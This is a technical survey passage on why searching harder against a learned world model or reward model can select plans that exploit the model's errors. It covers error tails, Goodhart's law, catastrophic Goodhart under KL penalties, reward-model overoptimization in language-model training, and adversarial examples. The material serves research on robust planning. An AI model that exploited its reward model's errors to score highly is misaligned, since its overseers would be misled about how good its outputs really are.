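Suppose a plan passes through H states, each worth between 0 and 1 point, so its total value lies between 0 and H. At each step, the model predicts how likely each possible next state is. Let ε_k be the share of probability that it assigns wrongly at step k, averaged over the states from which the robot takes that step. Let forecast k be the plan's expected value if the first k steps follow the real robot and the rest follow the model. Forecast 0 is then the model's predicted value, and forecast H − 1 is the true value.

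Forecasts k − 1 and k differ only in step k, which starts from a state that the real robot has reached. The model's mistake changes the outcome of that step with probability at most ε_k, and it can affect only the H − k points still to come. Adding up the differences gives

|v̂ − v| ≤ ε₁(H − 1) + ε₂(H − 2) + … + ε_(H−1) × 1.

If every ε_k equals ε, the sum is εH(H − 1)/2, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With ε = 0.001, a plan of 20 states can be off by 0.19 points out of 20. A plan of 200 states can be off by 19.9 points out of 200, about ten times as large a share of the total.

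*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the lemma in this step-by-step form. The sum includes only the model's errors on states that the chosen plan visits in reality, as it does in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026). If the mixed forecasts instead use the model first and reality afterwards, the sum includes the errors on states that the plan visits inside the model. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves this version.

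Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the lemma under a stronger assumption, that every transition probability and payoff in the model is nearly right for every state and action. The version whose bound grows with the square of the horizon came later. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that version both for the worst error in any state and for the average error on recorded data, and cites the quadratic growth to explain why some researchers limit a learned model's predictions to fewer than ten steps ahead.

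For long plans, the quadratic formula overstates the possible error, because a forecast that has already gone wrong cannot go wrong again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) corrects for this. It considers tasks with no fixed end, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so the total weight, 1/(1 − γ), acts as the horizon. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot hand earns one point for each step in which it holds a cup. The model predicts that the hand will never drop the cup, which makes the plan worth 100 points. The real hand has a 1% chance of dropping it at each step and earns nothing afterwards, so the true value is only about 50, half of what the model predicts. The usual lemma allows an error of up to 99 points here, while Lobel and Parr's limit is 49.7, which equals the actual error.

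Single-step accuracy can also mislead because the model has to work from its own predictions. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows this with a simple video game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a small bullseye that moves back and forth. The model sees only the current image, so it cannot tell which way a bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly. A model with the lowest possible single-step error draws a bullseye wrongly in the second image, producing an image the game never would. The model has never trained on such images, so it makes more mistakes in the third, and after a few steps the targets disappear. Another model makes the same errors when it starts from a real image but recovers when it starts from a faulty one, and is useful for planning.

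### Coverage ratios multiply from step to step

A plan can have a very large coverage ratio even when each of its movements is common in the recordings. Suppose the recordings come from a robot that chose at random between two movements at every step. Any particular sequence of 20 movements then has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, which is about one in a million. If the search always returns the same sequence, that plan's coverage ratio is about a million. An average error of 0.001 over recorded plans would guarantee only that the error on this plan is at most about 1,049. Even a ratio of 1.5 at each step multiplies to about 3,300 over 20 steps.

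The simulation lemma can reduce the problem, because it requires the model to be accurate on the states that the plan visits, and many different plans can pass through the same states. Suppose the two movements shift the robot one place left or right. A plan that alternates between them ends where it started, as do 17.6% of the random recordings, so the coverage ratio of that final state is only 5.7. A plan that always goes right ends 20 places away, where only one recording in a million ends. The two plans are equally rare as sequences, but the recordings contain plenty of evidence about the states along the first and almost none about the end of the second.

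*Q\* Approximation Schemes* lowers the ratio further by pooling the visits from all steps before comparing them with the data. A state that the plan reaches at step 3 counts as covered if it is common anywhere in the data. Pooling is valid when the same model predicts every step.

### Two conditions that are enough

Unlike a small average error, either of two other conditions guarantees a small error on the chosen action.

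One condition that limits the error on the chosen action is that the model's error is at most δ, in either direction, for every action the search can reach. The overestimate is then at most δ, and the regret is at most 2δ. The regret bound holds because, by the inequalities used to show why unbiased estimates disappoint, the regret is at most the error on the chosen action minus the error on the best one, and neither error exceeds δ in size. If the search did not find the highest prediction, the regret bound increases by the amount it fell short.

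Alagharu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems*, prove a theorem of this kind. Their world model predicts how something such as a rumour or an infection spreads through a network after an intervention, such as vaccinating certain people. A coding agent writes programs that choose the interventions, and the model scores the programs. If the model's single-step error is at most ε in every situation that the programs can reach within H steps, then

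regret ≤ 2 × B × H × ε + search shortfall,

where B is the range of possible scores. For a score from 0 to 100, ten steps and an error of 0.001, the model's part of the regret is at most 2 points. With an error of 0.01, it could be 20. The formula contains H rather than its square because the programs get one score at the end, with a fixed range. If each step earned points, B would grow with H and the square would return.

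The theorem also implies that the model ranks two programs correctly if one is truly better than the other by more than 2BHε. The researchers made ε smaller by having ordinary code apply the direct effect of each intervention, such as removing a link, so that the model had to learn only how things spread afterwards. Their programs matched or beat the strongest reported baseline in 138 of 141 settings, which is encouraging but does not show how small ε is. Training lowers the average error over recorded steps, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the worst error in any reachable situation. ε also measures the error in predictions for the whole network, so small errors at thousands of points can add up to a large one.

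In the example with one overrated action in 10,000, the worst error is 10, so the condition guarantees only that the regret is at most 20. A useful guarantee requires finding and repairing the rare errors or keeping the search away from them. Kearns and Singh took the second approach. Their algorithm counts a state as known only after it has tried every action there many times. Its planning model replaces all other states with a single state that gives no reward and has no exit, so a plan that leads into unknown states cannot look better than it is. However, the number of trials their proof requires grows with the fourth power of the number of states, which rules the method out for a robot that works from camera images.

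The other sufficient condition is that the model's error averages at most δ on the actions the search returns. The overestimate is then at most δ by definition, however inaccurate the model is on other actions. Checking this condition requires carrying out actions that the search selected. The bound holds only for that search, because in the example, raising N from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the overestimate from 0.95 to 6.3 without changing the model.

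A small error on the chosen actions does not limit the regret, as in the cup example, where the model's estimate for plan 8 was too low. To limit the regret, one also has to know the error on the best action. So Talvitie's limit on the loss from planning with a flawed model averages the error over the states visited by the chosen policy and those visited by the comparison policy.

A model can reliably compare two policies if it is accurate along the histories those policies can produce. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this for programs that decide which questions to ask before they act. A policy's predicted value differs from its true value by at most the sum of the errors along its possible histories, each weighted by the chance of reaching that history, plus any error in valuing the final decision. If one policy's predicted lead over another is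 larger than the two policies' combined errors, the first policy is better. One can estimate those errors from validation data if the data include the histories that the two policies produce.

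## How the tail of the error decides whether more searching helps

Rating more candidates raises the predicted value of the chosen action. Whether it also raises the true value depends on the error's tail, which also determines whether the overestimate grows only with √(log N). If errors quickly become rarer as they get larger, a very high prediction is strong evidence of a good action, but if large errors stay fairly common, it is mostly evidence of a large error.

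### What a very high prediction implies

Suppose half the available plans are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The model's prediction for each plan is the true value plus an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the predicted value of a plan is 5, either the plan is good and the error is 4, or the plan is bad and the error is 5. Good and bad plans are equally common, so the odds that this plan is good equal the probability density of an error of 4 divided by that of an error of 5.

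With normal errors, an error of 5 is 90 times rarer than an error of 4, and an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9. So the higher a plan's prediction, the less likely the plan is to be bad.

Laplace errors become exponentially rarer with distance from zero in either direction. Each extra point makes an error 4.1 times rarer, whether it grows from 2 to 3 or from 9 to 10. A prediction of 10 is therefore no better evidence of a good plan than a prediction of 2.

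Power-law errors are heavy-tailed. The example here is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². An error of 5 is 2.3 times rarer than an error of 4, but an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than an error of 9. When errors are this large, a bad plan is almost as likely as a good one to produce the same prediction, because it needs only a slightly larger error.

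The table gives the share of good plans among those with a given predicted value. Because good plans are worth 1 and bad ones 0, this share is also the average true value of all plans with that predicted value.

| Predicted value | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80% | 60% |
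| 100 | practically 100% | 80% | 51% |

As N grows, the highest prediction tends to rise, so the relevant row is further down the table. With normal errors, one prediction in a thousand exceeds 3.9 and one in a million exceeds 5.6. The share of good plans rises from 97% at 3.9 to 99.4% at 5.6, so more searching helps, but slowly. With power-law errors, the corresponding predictions are 6.5 and 60, and the share of good plans falls from 66% to 52%, barely better than a random choice.

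### The general rule

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved a general version of this result. It depends on how fast the logarithm of the error's density p falls as the error grows:

ψ(t) = −d log p(t)/dt.

ψ(t) measures how much log-probability falls when one more point of a prediction is attributed to error. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, it is t/σ², which grows without limit as t increases. For Laplace errors it is constant, and for Student's t errors with ν degrees of freedom it is about (ν + 1)/t when t is large, which shrinks to zero.

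The theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true value, that true values lie in a bounded range, and that the price approaches some limit λ, which may be infinite. As the predicted value grows, the average true value then approaches

m(λ) = average of v exp(λv) / average of exp(λv),

where both averages are over typical actions. If λ is infinite, this is the highest possible true value. If λ is zero, it is the ordinary average, which a random choice would also achieve. Any λ in between gives a plateau between the two. In the example with Laplace errors, λ is √2 and the formula gives the 80% in the table.

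Best-of-N has the same limits as N grows. So if λ is zero and the search beats a random choice at some N, there must be a best N, and searching beyond it loses some of the gain. Gui and colleagues calculated the best N for a case where half the plans are worth 0, half are worth 1, and the errors follow a Student's t-distribution. It was 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed the best N but reduced the gain there.

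If the slope of the error's log density never increases as the error grows, as with normal and Laplace errors, a higher prediction never implies a lower average true value, whatever mix of good and bad actions is available. Otherwise, there is always some mix of two true values for which a higher prediction can imply a lower average true value.

Even in the favourable case, more searching helps slowly. With normal errors and true values spread evenly up to a maximum, the gap between the chosen action's true value and that maximum shrinks like σ/√(2 log N). Halving the gap requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

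### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had found a similar division by studying correlations. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it. They kept only the top fraction α of options by predicted value and calculated how well predicted and true values correlated within that group. They call the law weak if the correlation falls to zero, making further selection useless, and strong if the correlation turns negative, making further selection harmful. Most of their theorems assume that error and true value are independent.

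If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, then beyond a certain degree of selection the correlation is exactly zero and the average true value stays constant. If true values and errors are both normal, the correlation also goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and the average true value keeps rising. If errors follow a power law, the correlation becomes negative, then returns to zero as the average true value falls back to where it started.

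The negative correlation arises because power-law errors above a given threshold exceed it by an average amount proportional to the threshold. A worse option needs a larger error for its prediction to pass the cutoff, and when it does pass, it tends to do so by a wider margin. The highest predictions among the options that pass therefore belong disproportionately to the worst ones.

For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting more narrowly can become counterproductive once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of the true values. A correlation of 0.99 between predicted and true values over all options, which most testers would consider excellent, corresponds to a ratio of 0.14, so the problem may begin at the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

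Heavy-tailed error does less harm if true values also have a heavy tail. When both follow power laws and the true values have the thicker tail, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, because an extreme prediction is more likely to come from an extremely good option. If the error has the thicker tail, selection still becomes harmful eventually, but later. In one example, the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the true values', and selection became harmful only around the top one in 4 million.

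They had only numerical results for log-normal errors, in which the average true value rose, fell and rose again, and they warn that the computation may be unreliable. The theorem of Gui and colleagues implies that the average must eventually return to that of a random choice, because log-normal tails are heavy.

### Why a KL penalty does not prevent it

Some systems limit how far a search may move from typical behaviour. The best-known example is training language models on human ratings. Developers first train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to maximize the predicted rating of its answers minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original language model. The predicted rating serves as the predicted value.

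Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty fails if the predicted values are heavy-tailed. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, exp(tx) times the probability of exceeding x goes to infinity as x grows. For any such distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first (Theorem 1).

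Suppose the original predictions exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, so they average 1.5. Raising the probability of a prediction above a million to one in 10,000 increases the average to about 150, but the KL divergence is only about 0.003. If the original probability of exceeding x were exp(−x), the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 100. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability of the extreme event times the logarithm of how many times more likely the event has become, and for heavy tails that logarithm grows too slowly to make the divergence large.

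Theorem 2 covers light tails. In that case, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average, and a divergence near zero leaves the average almost unchanged. Theorem 3 extends the construction to tasks in which each step has only one possible outcome and the score depends only on the final state, as when a language model writes an answer word by word. Together, the theorems imply that when true values are light-tailed and errors make the predictions heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high predicted value, almost no KL divergence, and a true value no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. The researchers think it more likely that predicted value and KL divergence would both keep growing during training.

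The paper's other three theorems assume that error and true value are independent. According to Theorem 4, if both are light-tailed and true values have no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. The paper's definition of light-tailed includes exponential errors, but with such errors no best policy exists once the penalty is weak enough. The theorem therefore needs errors with tails thinner than any exponential.

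Theorems 5 and 6 replace the penalty with a cut-off that accepts any option with a predicted value above t. Theorem 5 assumes that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and that the true values have a sufficiently thinner tail. As t rises, the average true value of the accepted options then returns to the ordinary average. Theorem 6 assumes instead that the probability of an error above a given size falls by an ever-growing factor with each extra point of size, and that true values have no upper limit. The average true value of the accepted options then grows without limit as t rises. The heavy tail therefore causes the danger under a cut-off as well as under the KL penalty.

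### When bad actions have noisier predictions

A learned world model's errors are rarely independent of how good a movement actually is. Its predictions are noisiest for movements that are rare in the recordings, as with the slow and fast plans earlier. Those movements are often poor ones, because competent operators usually make the recordings.

Even when errors are normally distributed, more searching can favor bad plans if the errors vary more for bad plans than for good ones. Suppose the errors in the earlier example, where plans are worth 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of 1 for good plans and 2 for bad ones. Among plans with a predicted value of 2, 67% are good. The share falls to 45% at 3, 14% at 4, and 1.5% at 5. A prediction of 5 is two and a half standard deviations above the true value for a bad plan but four for a good one, so a plan with that prediction is much more likely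 to be bad. With a large N, the search almost always returns a bad plan, while a random choice would return a good one half the time.

Gui and colleagues prove this for normal errors whose standard deviation σ(v) varies continuously with the true value v. The log-probability of a very high prediction s contains the terms −s²/(2σ(v)²) and sv/σ(v)². The first term dominates when s is large, and it depends on v only through σ(v). If a single true value has the widest errors, best-of-N therefore converges on actions with that value, even if they are the worst actions.

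They also simulated this case, with true values that ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 and averaged zero. When errors were widest for bad actions, the true value of the chosen action peaked and then fell as N grew in four of six settings. In the most extreme setting, it peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 1.94 at N = 512, well below the average for a random choice. In another of the four, it fell even though the model's ranking accuracy was 83%. When errors were widest for good actions, the true value kept rising up to N = 512 in all six settings.

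El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that stricter selection can do harm even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value. In their example, the error's tail is slightly thicker for worse options, and the average true value of the selected options goes to minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. A developer could report the error's mean and variance separately for good and bad actions and still miss this problem.

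Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two forms of dependence in detail. Under their revised definitions, Goodhart's law is strong if selection drives the true value to its minimum, weak if the true value stays below its maximum, and benign if the correlation fades but the true value still climbs to its maximum.

Their first case has normal true values with variance a, normal errors with variance b, and a covariance c between the two. Among options with predictions above a high threshold m, the average true value is about

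m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If true values vary more than errors do, the expected true value of the chosen option keeps rising with m, so more searching helps. Otherwise, a + c can be negative, and the expected true value then falls as the prediction rises. An ordinary test would reveal this problem, because a + c is also the covariance between predicted and true values over all options. But an ordinary test might miss the problem when errors are normal with a spread that varies, as in the example above.

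In their other case, true values follow an exponential distribution that starts at 0, and errors follow a power law in which large errors occur mainly at low true values. Selection drives the true value to zero, and surprisingly it does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. This happens because in their setup, a lighter tail means a true value must be closer to zero to produce an error of a given size. One therefore cannot rank models by the thickness of the error's tail alone.

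Kwa and colleagues also warn that more searching can stop helping even when every error is light-tailed and unbiased. Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is exact for any true value outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, it makes normal errors that average zero. Nearly all of the highest predictions then come from inside the range, so the true value of the selected options cannot keep growing. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1. When errors have the same spread throughout the range, a very high prediction most likely comes from a true value near the top, where the smallest error is needed to produce it.

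### A map of simulated searches

The limits describe what happens at very large N, so Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N at sizes people use, up to N = 512, with nine types of error. They ran each type at six levels of correlation between predicted and true values, from 0.5 to 0.95, with 20,000 sets of candidates for every combination. In the main set of 54 combinations, true values were spread evenly over a bounded range. They counted a combination as a downturn only if the drop from the peak to N = 512 was statistically clear.

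| Type of error | Downturns, out of 6 | Behaviour up to N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | Keeps rising |
| Laplace | 0 | Levels off |
| Student's t, 30 degrees of freedom | 0 | Keeps rising |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0 | Mostly levels off |
| Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom | 6 | Rises, then falls |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 6 | Rises, then falls |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 6 | Rises, then falls |
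| Student's t, 2.5 degrees of freedom | 6 | Rises, then falls |
| Normal, proportional to the true value | 0 | Keeps rising |

All 24 downturns are in the rows for the four heaviest tails, and in those rows they occur at every level of correlation. A higher correlation only made them start at a larger N and reduced their size. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32 and shrank the drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true value. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the best N was 128 and the drop was a negligible 0.02.

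Student errors with 30 degrees of freedom are also heavy-tailed, so the true value must eventually fall as N grows. But the gain over a random choice shrinks only like N^(−1/30), which halves each time N grows by a factor of about a billion. For practical purposes such errors behave like normal ones, because a search may never be large enough to show the fall.

In the last row, the errors are equally wide for the best and worst actions, so the smaller term, sv/σ², determines the result, and it favours the best actions. So noise that grows with the size of the true value is harmless if it grows equally in both directions.

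The true values of the available actions matter too. The same nine error types gave 28 downturns out of 54 when true values took only two levels, and 17 when they followed a normal distribution, which has no upper limit.

### Curves measured with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before most of this theory existed. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these scores, then searched for outputs that the smaller models scored highly. As the search continued, the true score rose and then fell while the predicted score kept rising, which they called *overoptimization*.

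For best-of-N, the gain in true score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls beyond that. They chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model to score highly, the last d in the formula becomes log d. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true scores. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given divergence.

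*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also showed that independent, normally distributed true values and errors could not explain their curves. Under those conditions, the expected true value rises linearly with the prediction, with a slope equal to the true values' share of the total variance, so the gain is smaller than predicted but never reverses. The downturns must therefore come from errors that have another distribution or depend on the true value.

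Two years later, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random strings of words and symbols looked roughly normal. So did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model, but its scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

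If light-tailed scores imply light-tailed errors, then dependence between the error and the true value is the more likely cause of the 2022 downturns, and Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation. They add that a stronger search might have found a heavier tail, and that the reward models used in 2022 may have differed from the open ones. These measurements are old and cover small models, so they are weak evidence about the tails of current systems, and even weaker evidence about world models for robots.

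More recent work identifies another reason for searching to stop helping. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much a search can gain if the reward model learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. For normal true values with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain is at most

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

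where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others, so the search can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones among them. Since K is roughly log N for best-of-N, more candidates cannot raise this ceiling once N is well above pM, even if the errors have no heavy tail.

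In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the measured gains. The gain also grows slowly with more data. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

### Reading the tail from data

A *log-survival plot* can reveal a heavy tail. It uses many plans known to be about equally bad, so that differences in their predicted values are differences in error. For each score, it shows the logarithm of the share of plans with a higher prediction. As the score increases, the curve's downward slope approaches λ, the limiting drop in this logarithm per extra point of error. The curve keeps getting steeper for normal errors, becomes a straight line for Laplace errors, and flattens out for power-law errors. Gui and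 colleagues recommend making such a plot before choosing N.

The curves are hard to tell apart because they separate only far out in the tail. The next table gives the share of errors above a given size for the three distributions in the opening example, which all have a standard deviation of 1.

| Error above | Normal | Laplace | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
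| 3 | 0.13% | 0.72% | 0.69% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.00004% | 0.02% |

Up to a size of 2, the power law produces the fewest large errors. In a test on 1,000 bad plans, Laplace and power-law errors would each exceed 3 about seven times, so the tester could not tell whether a search would level off or get worse.

A rare heavy-tailed component is even harder to detect. Suppose the errors are normal except in one plan out of 100,000, where they follow a power law. Gui and colleagues prove that any such component, however rare, brings the true value of the chosen plan back to that of a random choice as N grows. But if a share η of plans has the unusual errors, they change the average true value at a given N by at most Nη times the range of true values. Here that is 1% of the range at N = 1,000, while a search with N = 1,000,000 almost certainly includes several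 such plans. A curve that rises up to N = 1,000 is therefore no evidence about a search a thousand times larger.

Plotting the scores of all plans together can also mislead, because a heavy tail may come from some plans being exceptionally good. A light tail doesn't prove the model safe either. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, both groups have normal errors and both curves steepen, yet the highest scores belong to bad plans. It is better to plot good and bad plans separately and compare them. If every plan either succeeds or fails, the odds of success at score s are the overall odds multiplied by the density of successful plans at s and divided by the density of failed plans at s. This holds for any kind of error, dependent or not. Gui and colleagues audited real candidate pools and found that the spread of the top scores alone was a poor guide to where a smaller N would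 help.

Many scores also have a ceiling, like the 100 points for the cup, so their tails cannot be infinite. Kwa and colleagues still treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. Capping the scores can prevent catastrophic Goodhart in training with a KL penalty, because that training depends on how high the scores are. Best-of-N depends only on their order, so compressing the scale without changing the order does not change which plan it picks.

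Some papers use "heavy tail" differently. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) works with scores between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy if many answers score close to 1. It measures this for each question with the Hill estimator, which here divides a reference score's distance from 1 by the distance of each score above it, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. The estimates varied widely across 500 questions. In the paper's experiments, best-of-N often started to lose true reward as N grew towards 1,024, and a selection rule that became more cautious for "heavy" tails avoided much of the loss. The estimator is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and scores that form several clusters can distort it. It also describes the predictions rather than the errors, so it cannot distinguish a question with many excellent answers from one with many overrated ones.

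## When a plan is an adversarial example of the model

An image classifier can label nearly every test image correctly and still be confidently wrong about images that someone found by searching for its mistakes. Researchers call such an image an *adversarial example*. A planner searches a world model in much the same way, so it can return an *adversarial plan*, which the model predicts will succeed but which fails when a robot carries it out.

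### Images that fool a classifier

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported that a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. The paper suggests that the network can still have high test accuracy because such images may be so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, even though they lie close to nearly every image in the test set. Their coverage ratio would then be enormous, because a search finds one every time.

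A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to find them. One test used a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s using a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. The researchers worked out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would favour the wrong digit, then changed it in that direction by a quarter of the range from black to white. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits. A larger neural network, which misread about 1% of ordinary digits, misread 89% of the altered ones with an average confidence of 98%.

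Random changes of the same size often have no effect, because the effects of changing different pixels cancel out. Adding random noise to the training images therefore helped little, and the network still misread 86% to 90% of the altered digits.

These attacks start from a real image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead searched for any image that a classifier would label with high confidence. They found images that the classifier labelled as a lion or another familiar object with 99.99% confidence, though no person could recognize them and some looked like television static. This search is closer to planning, since a planner also builds its plan from scratch. One of their methods, an evolutionary algorithm, needs only the scores of the candidates it tries, as CEM does.

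### The planner as attacker

The parts of the two searches correspond as follows.

| Searching against a classifier | Planning with a world model |
|---|---|
| Pixels of the image | Movements in the plan |
| Score for the class "cat" | Predicted value of the plan |
| Search for the image with the highest score | Search for the plan with the highest predicted value |
| The image does not show a cat | The plan fails when the robot carries it out |

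Adversarial examples for a classifier usually come from someone deliberately searching for inputs that fool it. A planner does the same kind of search in its normal operation, so its model can fail this way without anyone intending it. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model."

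The researchers' example was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a neural network to predict the reactor's behaviour, using records of an ordinary controller running it. They then used a gradient search through the network to look for valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. When the researchers ran it, the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals.

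Boney and colleagues also found that gradient search, the more efficient method, exploited the model's errors more than CEM did. On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, CEM earned an average score of about 11,000. Gradient search with the same models failed completely, because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. It reached about 12,800 once the researchers penalized plans unlike the recorded ones. On Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart and there are far fewer numbers to choose, neither search exploited the model's errors.

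### How small errors add up

A linear model shows why the number of choices matters. Suppose a plan consists of d numbers, and changing the i-th number by ηᵢ changes the model error by wᵢηᵢ. The total change in the error is then

w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + w_dη_d.

For simplicity, suppose every weight is +m or −m, and each number changes by exactly ε, up or down. If the directions are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the total is typically about εm√d in size. If a search matches each direction to the sign of its weight, all the terms add up, and the total is εmd, about √d times as large.

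Suppose changing any one number in a plan shifts the model's error by 0.01 points. If the plan has 10,000 numbers, changing them all at random shifts the error by about 1 point, while changes chosen by search shift it by 100. A tester who tries random variations of the plan would conclude that the model is accurate to about a point. The classifier for 3s and 7s is a real example. Its images have 784 pixels, so a searched change shifts the error 28 times as much as a random one.

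Plans contain fewer numbers than images. A Push-T plan has 30 two-dimensional movements, or 60 numbers, which gives a factor of about 8, compared with nearly 400 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. But a planner may make any movement its settings allow, whereas someone who alters an image tries to keep the change invisible.

How much of the possible error a search finds depends on the type of search. The best of 9,000 random changes reaches about half of the maximum error when the plan has 60 numbers, but only 4% when it has 10,000. CEM gets further with the same number of predictions because the elites of each round are shifted slightly in the harmful direction on every number, and the next round starts from their mean. A gradient search finds the whole direction in one calculation.

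Restricting the search to fewer directions helps less than one might expect. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that, to alter the label given by a linear classifier with d input dimensions, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest change an unrestricted search can find. A search restricted to m randomly chosen directions needs a change about √(d/m) times as large as that smallest change, so a search limited to 1% of the directions needs one only about ten times as large. They extended the result to non-linear classifiers whose boundary between classes curves gently enough.

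A planner follows the predicted value, which contains real improvement as well as error. Let g be the list of slopes of the true value, one for each number in the plan, and let w be the corresponding list for the error. A small gradient step moves the plan along g + w. If the two lists are unrelated, their product nearly cancels, and the share of the predicted gain that is real is

|g|²/(|g|² + |w|²).

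If the error slopes are a third as large as the true slopes, 90% of the predicted gain is real. But near the plan that is actually best, the true slopes shrink towards zero while the error slopes do not, so almost all further predicted gain is error. The search stops only where the two sets of slopes cancel, which is past the best plan.

The model's error can make the true value rise and then fall during a single search. Suppose the true value falls with the squared distance from the best plan, and the error is linear. A gradient search then moves in a straight line towards the plan that the model rates highest. If that plan and the starting plan are equally far from the best plan, in unrelated directions, the true value peaks halfway along the line and then falls back to its starting level.

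Real networks are not linear, and researchers still disagree about why they have adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause is that many networks respond almost linearly to their inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's response is less linear in the direction of Goodfellow's attack than in random directions, the opposite of what this explanation requires. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that networks are vulnerable because they represent more concepts than they have neurons, which makes the concepts interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that such interference is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. The linear model therefore illustrates how small errors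 can add up but does not explain every case.

### Longer searches that lose solved problems

Testers can check a model's prediction for a plan by running the plan on a robot or in a simulator and comparing the result with the prediction. This is an advantage over testing with images, where people have to judge whether a picture shows a cat.

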